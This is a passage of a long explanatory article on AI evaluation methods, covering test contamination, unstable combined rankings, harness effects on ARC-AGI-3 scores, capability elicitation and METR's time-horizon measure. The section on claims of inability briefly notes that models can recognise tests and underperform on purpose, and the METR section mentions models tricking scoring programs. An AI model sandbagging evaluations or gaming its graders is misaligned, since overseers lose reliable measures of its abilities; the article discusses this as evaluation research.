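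Wang and Heckel used this method on a base model for mathematics and several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions' reported scores averaged about 27 points above the base model's, but that gap almost vanished once all the models had the same preparation. Models trained on the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage, so the method doesn't erase every difference.

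To check whether practising on a test's own questions amounts to contamination, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of a test and found that they did almost equally well on the other half. They also found that a lack of practice can hide ability. On a test of medical diagnosis, base models did poorly at first but became about as accurate as human doctors after this kind of practice.

### Why combined rankings are unstable

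People often combine many tasks into one ranking to get a fuller picture of the models. Some leaderboards do this by counting how often each model beats the others, so the order of two models can depend on a third.

Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks and loses on the other two, so A ranks first. A weak model, C, then joins the comparison. It loses to B on every task but beats A on the two tasks that A lost to B.

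| Model | Wins before C joins | Wins after C joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 out of 5 | 6 out of 10 |
| B | 2 out of 5 | 7 out of 10 |
| C | – | 2 out of 10 |

B is now first, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B on three of the five tasks. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) connects this to a theorem about elections by the economist Kenneth Arrow. If tasks are voters and models are candidates, no method of combining the rankings can meet all four of these reasonable conditions: it works for any set of rankings, it places one model above another if every task does, no single task determines the whole result, and the order of any two models doesn't depend on other models.

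Averaging scores avoids this problem but creates another, because tasks with a wide spread of scores count for more. Suppose A scores 90% on one yes-or-no task and 55% on another, while B scores 70% on both. A leads by 72.5% to 70%. If someone replaces half of the first task's answer key with random answers, A's expected score on it falls to 70% and B's to 60%. A is still better at that task, but B now leads overall by 65% to 62.5%.

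Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes of this kind that would disturb real leaderboards the most. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks, the worst changes reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. On SuperGLUE, whose eight language tasks are more alike, they reversed 12%. Among the leaderboards that average scores, those whose tasks disagreed more were easier to disturb (a correlation of 0.96). These are worst cases, and ordinary changes would disturb the rankings less.

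A ranking based on one task is more stable than one that combines several, because different tasks can rank the models differently. When Zhang and Hardt split ImageNet into 20 parts and treated each one as a task, the combined ranking hardly changed. But a single task covers less, so evaluators who want a broader test have to accept a less stable ranking.

### How far benchmarks agree

Despite these problems, a model that scores well on one language benchmark tends to score well on others. If every benchmark measured a separate ability, a model's score on one would be little help in predicting its scores on the rest. Researchers test this by calculating how much of the variation in scores a single number for each model can explain.

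| Study | What it covers | Variation that one number accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| *One Capability or Many?* (2026) | Benchmarks for leading models | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues, ordinary testing | 61 models, 24 benchmarks | 70% |
| Zhang and colleagues, equal preparation | 61 models, 24 benchmarks | 86% |
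| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) | 134 models, 8 safety benchmarks | 47% |

Researchers call this number a general factor. Earlier work also found strong agreement between benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews one study that found an average correlation of 0.73. Researchers have had less success dividing the general factor into separate abilities, such as reasoning and comprehension, and one well-known model with several factors fitted the data poorly.

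The safety benchmarks are the exception. Explaining their scores required three factors, and how strictly a model refused requests was almost uncorrelated with how truthful it was (0.01). A model's general strength is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in these respects.

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into a single scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how it built a similar index for mathematics. It used item response theory, but added a number, a, for how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. For ability θ and difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is then

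1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly if a is 1, and an 88% chance if a is 2. Software looks for the values that best fit all the results, so models can share a scale even if they took different tests.

A general factor in benchmark scores could reflect a real common ability, or it could arise because some developers prepare their models for every popular benchmark. Giving all models equal preparation helps to separate these explanations. If uneven preparation had caused the agreement between benchmarks, equal preparation should have weakened it, but Zhang and colleagues found that the agreement grew stronger. The general factor also rose with the amount of computing power used in training.

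Epoch AI's results suggest that preparation still matters for the leading models. Progress sped up on three of the four measures Epoch AI studied, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for these conditions. But it could have missed a change, because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models that drove the faster progress on the other measures.

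### Testing a high score with new questions

High scores on many benchmarks are good evidence that a model is stronger overall than one with low scores. They are weaker evidence of a particular ability, and a high score on one old public test may depend a lot on memorized answers. The best way to check for memorization is to test the model on new questions it can't have seen.

Sometimes the new questions make little difference. *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, has a public and a private half. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two halves correlated at about 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public half.

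*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) found a much larger difference. The best agent solved 19.25% of its recent bug reports, which were collected in the style of SWE-bench, while leading agents had reported scores above 60% on SWE-bench Verified. Memory doesn't explain all of that gap, because agents on the older leaderboard often had many more attempts. Agents also solved 22.96% of the new bugs in projects that SWE-bench had used, compared with 18.89% in other projects. They may have been familiar with the old projects, but the bugs may also have differed in difficulty.

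New questions can change models' scores without changing their ranking. *SWE-rebench* (2025) tested open models on bugs from March and April 2025, and DeepSeek's models scored higher than the others on both those bugs and SWE-bench Verified.

To find out whether new questions are harder than the old ones, evaluators can also test an older model whose training ended before the original test came out. Suppose a new model falls from 80% on the old questions to 65% on the new ones. If the older model falls by about as much, the new questions are probably harder. If it falls only from 50% to 48%, the new model has lost 13 points more, which suggests that memory helped it on the old questions. With 200 questions in each set, however, the margin of error on that difference is also about 13 points if the results are independent. Evaluators would need about 800 questions in each set to halve it.

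Evaluators can't detect practice with a test's format by writing new questions in the same format, because a model that has practised multiple choice will do better on any multiple-choice test. They can check for it by changing the format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, or by preparing all the models equally. A buyer whose work closely resembles the test may not need this check, because the practice will help with that work too.

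## Whether a failed test shows that an ability is missing

Low scores can mislead too. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, even though it had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two settings in the harness raised the score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model.

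The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of games that come with no instructions. A model receives each frame of a game as a grid of colours and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. Its score depends on how many actions it takes on each level compared with people. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Researchers have since run many elicitation experiments on ARC-AGI-3 and measured how much several kinds of effort raise scores.

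### How much each kind of effort adds

Better instructions are usually the easiest change to try. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that a general change to the prompt raised ARC-AGI-3 scores by about 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. Software written specially for the benchmark added about seven more points, even with the strongest model. The agents that scored higher also cost more to run, so some of the gain may come from the extra spending.

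A new harness can raise a score far more. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games, over six times its official result. The harness instructed the model to write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against each turn's result, and plan with the program once those predictions were reliable. *Schema* (2026) takes a similar approach and concludes that leading models don't lack the ability to understand unfamiliar environments. In one test without planning software, the model's program correctly reproduced all 252 earlier moves, but the agent had to work out its routes itself and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system. It would have received a poor score for efficiency even though it understood the rules.

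Evaluators can't assume their own harness is good. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, asked AI models to write a harness, play five games through it and revise it twice. Scores across 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly full marks. Differences between the models may explain part of that range, but an evaluator who had tried only one of the bad harnesses would have learned very little about what the model could do.

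More computing time per answer also helps, especially on hard problems. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. However, it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, higher than at low effort. The foundation runs each setting only once, so this may be partly due to chance.

Further training can bring out ability that a prompt doesn't. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it to raise scores on school maths by 22 points, but it is hard to know how much of that ability the training created and how much was already there. Wang and Heckel's result on medical diagnosis is clearer. They rewarded models for repeating their own most frequent answers, which could hardly have taught the models medicine, so most of the knowledge must have been there from the start.

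### What repeated attempts can do

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a computer each time it tries. If the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. An evaluator who stops after ten tries has an 82% chance of seeing no success at all.

The calculation assumes that someone can recognise a success. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, but a person with 100 different answers to a medical question may not know which one is right, and picking one at random brings the chance of a right answer back to 2%. An imperfect checker helps only partly. If it accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, an answer it accepts has about a 29% chance of being right.

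It also assumes that every task has the same 2% chance. An average of 2% could come from very different abilities:

| Tries per task | Every task has a 2% chance | Half the tasks have a 4% chance, the rest none | The agent always solves 2% of tasks and never the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 2% |

One try per task can't distinguish these cases, so there is good reason to report results for several numbers of tries. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% within four attempts on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each attempt at every task would be expected to get the same score, since 1 − 0.3⁴ is about 99.2%.

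Repeated tries can also work better than independent ones if the agent learns from them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), coding agents play ARC-AGI-3 games repeatedly and revise their strategy based on their scores. In the official test, models can't see their scores.

### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

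The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. A model usually reasons in private before it makes a move. The standard harness discards this reasoning after every move and keeps only a record of the game and the model's visible replies. The model is invited to write notes in those replies. When the record gets too long, the harness drops the oldest part. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every move. The adapted version, the Provider Adapter harness, keeps the private reasoning and replaces old material with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction.

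ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a full set of results for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact, the model did better without reasoning than it did with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. At maximum reasoning, the run with memory intact also cost less, at about $17,000 compared with about $26,000 for the standard run.

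In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) changed the standard harness one part at a time to find out which change matters most. The experiment used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games, where the two harnesses' scores were 63 points apart. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 43% of the gap when the model was not invited to take notes, and 86% when it was. Summaries plus retained reasoning closed all of it. Good notes may therefore provide much of the benefit of retained reasoning, but each figure comes from a single run per game.

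Lencevicius also built a much simpler test, in which a model learns a fact early and later needs it to choose between ten options. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, chose correctly in all 200 episodes when it could see the full history. It also got all 200 right when the harness had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again. When it couldn't look it up, it got only 15 right (7.5%), slightly fewer than the 20 expected from guessing. Adding one sentence that invited the model to carry notes forward raised its success rate to 28.5%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 got none right without the fact, because it chose no option rather than guess. Someone who saw only the low scores might have thought that neither model could do the task.

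### Whether the adapted score belongs to the model

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, and there are reasons to agree. The standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes that a future AI with human-level general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. The standard harness also treats every company's models alike. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with it, according to Faisal, so a bad test can't fully explain GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. OpenAI's model seems to be worse at working from only what it writes down.

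The Provider Adapter gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, or a summary of them, but no information about the games. People who play the games also keep their thoughts between moves. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and offers the same settings to its customers. The adapted score is therefore the better measure of the model's capability. The standard score measures the narrower skill of solving the games while relying on visible notes.

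François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost. By this rule, the 100% counts as GPT-6.2 Astra's own result. The 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to attribute, because people designed the method of writing and checking a program that represents the rules. Another harness lets the model run code, and ARC Prize describes its results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

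Whether a result is due to the model or the harness matters when comparing models, and the choice of harness can change their ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the standard harness. But on ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists one score per model without naming the harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%. The distinction hardly matters for judging danger, because if a criminal can get a harmful result by putting a model in a clever harness, the harm is the same either way.

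### Limited claims of inability

Another reason to distrust low scores is that models can recognise tests and score below their ability. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

Tests alone can't prove an upper bound on ability, but evaluators can still make a narrower claim. They might report that, as of December 2026, a model completed none of 20 hacking tasks in 100 tries each, using a standard coding agent, with $1,000 to spend on each task and no further training. Readers can then decide whether those conditions cover the situation they care about.

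A claim that a model lacks an ability needs a full account of the effort behind the test. ARC Prize publishes the model's settings, the cost and recordings of the games. It keeps extra tools such as code execution off unless it declares otherwise, and promises to explain why if it leaves out a reasoning level. Its policy also caps each run at $10,000, although all the GPT-6 Astra runs in its published results cost more. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting the success rate per dollar and the chance of success over many attempts. If each try in the earlier example costs $10, a success costs $500 on average, which a criminal gang could afford much more easily than a bored teenager.

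Evaluators should put at least as much effort into drawing out an ability as the people their claim is about could. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) notes that most benchmark harnesses are minimal, while programmers give their agents documentation, instructions and extra tools. Users also differ in skill. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) finds GPT-6.2 Astra highly useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence, though most feedback on it has been negative. A claim about what novices could do with a model therefore needs tests with novices or a generous imitation of them, and a claim about well-funded attackers needs a team of experts. If the developer plans to release the weights, evaluators should also test the model after further training, because anyone with enough computing power could train it further.

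Evaluators also need a safety margin for methods that they haven't tried. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and evaluators measure 13%. If they allow for the score to triple, they get 39%, which is still below the threshold. That margin would have been about right for the two settings that OpenAI changed, but far too small for the custom harness, which multiplied the same model's score by 6.4. Multiplying is even less useful when scores are near zero. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% in the official harness and 50.2% in the NVIDIA one, although the two results may not cover the same games. It may work better to base the margin on difficulty, so that evaluators claim a model can't do a dangerous task only if it also fails much easier versions of it.

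Sometimes testers cannot conclude that a model lacks an ability, however wide a margin they allow. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Finally, a claim that a model lacks an ability needs an expiry date. ARC Prize dates GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% to 9 July 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on 2 September. A claim in early July that AI couldn't play these games would have been wrong within two months. A claim about GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have lasted 20 days, until OpenAI published its new settings. Evaluators should therefore retest an old model when someone finds a better way to use it, even if the claim's expiry date is months away.

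### When more effort stops helping

A margin can be smaller if there is evidence that further elicitation no longer raises the score. One sign is a flattening curve. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models get more time to reason. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra gained 21.1, 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points with successive steps up in effort from low to maximum. That curve was approaching the model's limit in that harness only. An evaluator might reasonably have guessed from it that the model's overall limit was somewhere below 70%, but the model scored 99.9% in the other harness.

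A failed test is more convincing evidence that an ability is missing if scores stay flat when evaluators vary several things, including the harness, the number of tries and the amount of further training. The evidence is stronger still if teams that worked separately agree, since they are less likely to have made the same mistake. Scores had clearly not levelled off across the 27 harnesses in Lehmann and Vahdati's study.

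Evaluators can also check whether something other than a missing ability is causing the failures. Lencevicius repeated the needed fact just before GPT-6 Luna had to use it, and the model then succeeded every time, so its earlier failures came from losing the fact. If a model still fails after evaluators give it the missing information and remove every incidental obstacle, it is more likely to lack the ability. It also helps to try the same methods on a model known to have the ability, as Kaur proposes.

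Testing whether a change helps a model takes enough runs to detect a small gain. Lencevicius cites one ARC-AGI-3 competitor who added features to a harness one at a time and found that almost none improved on the original, but the differences were within the variation between runs. Even with 200 tasks and a score near 50%, two independent test runs have to differ by about ten points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Five changes that each added three points could add 15 together, but each would look useless on such a test.

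## Whether tests can keep up with stronger models

Once models score nearly perfectly on a benchmark, it has little room left to measure further improvement. Models can now go from very low scores to nearly perfect ones within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure that should stay useful for longer than a percentage score, which can't rise above 100. It reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When models master hour-long tasks, evaluators can add day-long ones and keep the same scale. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes at the time.

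### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts by measuring how long tasks take people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate.

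Each model then attempts every task about six times, and software scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes in case the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

Next, METR fits a curve to each model's results. It assumes that every time the task length doubles, the log-odds of success fall by the same amount. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) For a task of length t, the chance of success is

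1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

where b is the drop in log-odds per doubling and h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Software finds the values of b and h that best fit the model's results, and h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and its log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task has to be 2.3 halvings shorter than 10 hours, or about 2 hours. The same curve gives the model's chances at other lengths:

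| Length of task for a skilled person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

A model with a headline horizon of 10 hours would therefore have a horizon of 3 minutes for a user who needs 99% reliability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and because a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

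The 80% horizon isn't an independent check on the 50% one, since both come from the same two fitted numbers. In January 2026 METR pointed out that a model's 80% horizon can go down when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails, because that improvement can make the fitted curve flatter.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

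The comparison is also with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, because METR's tasks require no knowledge of a particular company or its code. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks at 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles. It recommends treating the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the kind of task and on who set the baseline.

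### Running out of long tasks

Although a time horizon has no maximum, the tasks in a test limit how long a horizon it can measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expansion from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. Even so, the expansion made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more precise, with the upper end of its 95% interval falling from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

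The improvement lasted about three weeks. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

The interval is so wide because evaluators need failures as well as successes to locate the 50% point. If a model solves most of the one-hour tasks and few of the four-hour ones, its horizon must lie in between. If it solves most of the longest tasks, the curve could cross 50% at slightly longer tasks or at much longer ones. No task in METR's set was longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

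With so few failures to go on, small choices in the analysis start to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) changed several of them for Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 12-hour estimate |
|---|---|
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Falls to about 7 hours |
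| Treat all tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | Falls by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Falls by perhaps 25–40% |

Surprisingly, the first change improves the model's results but shortens its horizon. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks. The standard curve allows for almost no such failures, so the software flattens the whole curve to fit them, and the curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the horizon is shorter.

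A model could also have learned the public tasks from its training data. Including them raised Opus 4.6's time horizon from 7 hours to 12, and almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. If so, the horizon rose by 5 hours largely because a few tasks happened to suit the model.

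The human completion times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. All of these adjusted figures still fall within the original interval, so the published uncertainty was about right, but the interval is too wide to show whether a new model is better than the last one.

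In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later METR tried to find an upper bound for Claude Mythos 5 by running it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR reported that it could not establish an upper bound with these tasks and would have needed more hard ones.

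### New tasks in November 2026

In November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate of doubling every seven months.

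In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The revised guess was about tasks like those in METR's old set. The 27-hour figure comes from the new, harder tasks, so although it is closer to the earlier guess, it may not be quite comparable with the revised one.

### Why the trend is firmer than the level

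METR's chart shows how long a task each model can do, which is called the model's horizon. The growth rate of these horizons can be much more reliable than the horizons themselves, because many errors multiply every horizon by about the same factor. Suppose the professionals METR timed take twice as long as a typical expert. Reported horizons of 8 hours for one model and 16 hours for a later one should then be 4 and 8 hours, but the horizon has still doubled.

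Such an error also has a limited effect on forecasts. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, halving every horizon delays the date when models reach any given task length by 3.6 months. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the delay would be only about a year.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how far this holds. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from one or two attempts or from an estimate. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the calculation, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. If the people METR timed were all faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current rate.

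METR also ignores failed human attempts. If one person finishes a task in three hours and two others give up after eight, METR records three hours, which makes the task look easier than it was. Accounting for these failures raised time horizons by 28 to 47%.

Errors that grow with task length could distort the trend. For example, METR may have had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks. They would finish faster than typical experts, so METR would underestimate how long the longest tasks take, and therefore how much horizons have grown. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

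Changing the tasks can also alter the trend. When METR expanded its set in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the line between them. The 10% figure therefore covers different ways of analysing one set of tasks, and a new set can make a bigger difference.

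Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time.

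The curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are barely harder for models. A model that moved from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore improved much less than a model that moved from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by fitting it to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicting the results on the rest. It did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new horizon estimates for some of those models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

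Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They plotted their estimates of each model's ability without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart. METR may therefore have tracked ability well while assigning the wrong times to part of the scale.

The flat stretch mostly affects older models, but there could be another among tasks longer than 30 hours, which the analysed set didn't include. If so, a small improvement there would make horizons jump. Over a steep stretch, horizons would barely move despite real progress. We can't tell from the past trend which to expect. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to METR's results and finds that they describe the past equally well but disagree strongly about the future.

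### What longer tasks cost

Evaluators can respond by writing longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of expert work, which costs about $1 million at $300 an hour. This estimate assumes that everyone succeeds, and it excludes the work of designing the tasks and testing the scoring software. Evaluators can save money by estimating the times, as METR did for most of its long tasks, but then the horizon of the strongest models depends on those estimates rather than on measured times.

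Money spent on new tasks buys a limited period of use. Suppose the best model completes half of a new set of 27-hour tasks, its log-odds of success again fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, and horizons double every 3.6 months. After four doublings, or a little over 14 months, the best model would complete about 92% of the tasks. With the seven-month doubling time, reaching that rate would take more than two years.

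Truly long tasks may also be hard to find. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. In a truly long task, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, as when a programmer fixes one fault in a complex system and the fix exposes another.

Cotra suspects that few projects stay this hard to divide as they get longer. Two people can't usefully share the work of fixing one failing test, but a team can split a month-long project into pieces and may finish it sooner. If most large projects are collections of tasks that take a week or two, a model that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and a 1,000-hour horizon would mean little.

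Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues suggests measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. That would distinguish a project that a team can divide from a proof that one mathematician has to think about for a year, but hiring teams to set the baseline would cost even more.

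### Tasks that software can't score

Longer tasks also tend to be harder to grade. Software can check whether a program runs, but not whether a research plan is good. METR's November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments.

Models were worse than people at rating the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by models useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile, but they could both be true if an evaluation can clear the bar without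 being one that METR would use. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often have an AI model grade the answers instead. They can correct for the judge's mistakes by asking people to grade a random sample of the same answers and measuring how often the judge was wrong. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of ρ with the human ones, and the judge grades a very large number of answers, evaluators need only

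1 − ρ²

times as many human grades as they would without the judge, for the same precision.

A judge that is much better than the model it grades can greatly reduce the number of human grades needed. Suppose the model answers 60% of questions correctly and the judge is right 99% of the time, with its mistakes evenly split between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. About 40 human grades, combined with the judge's verdicts, then estimate the model's accuracy as precisely as 1,000 human grades alone.

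The best available judge for a frontier model may be no better than the model itself. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge grades 90% of those answers correctly. If the judge passes wrong answers as often as it fails right ones, evaluators still need about 800 human grades to measure the model's accuracy as precisely as they could with 1,000 human grades and no judge.

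The best case is a judge that never accepts a wrong answer. Out of every 1,000 answers, it would accept 800, all of them right, and reject 200, of which 100 are right. Its acceptances are completely reliable, but among the answers it rejects, right ones are as common as wrong ones. Evaluators would then need about 560 human grades. In general, if a model gives the right answer a share p of the time, where p is at least half, and the judge's verdicts are right no more often than that, the number of human grades can't fall below

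1 / (2p)

of the original number. Since p is never more than 1, the best possible correction saves at most half of the human grading.

The limit applies only when people grade a random sample. If evaluators knew that the judge never accepted a wrong answer, they could check only its rejections and avoid far more human grading, though they would need human grades to learn that about the judge. The limit also doesn't apply where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A weak model with a reliable answer key can grade a strong one, and so can a program that tests whether software works. The limit matters most for tasks like judging arguments, which have no answer key and which models still do worse than people.

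### What METR uses instead

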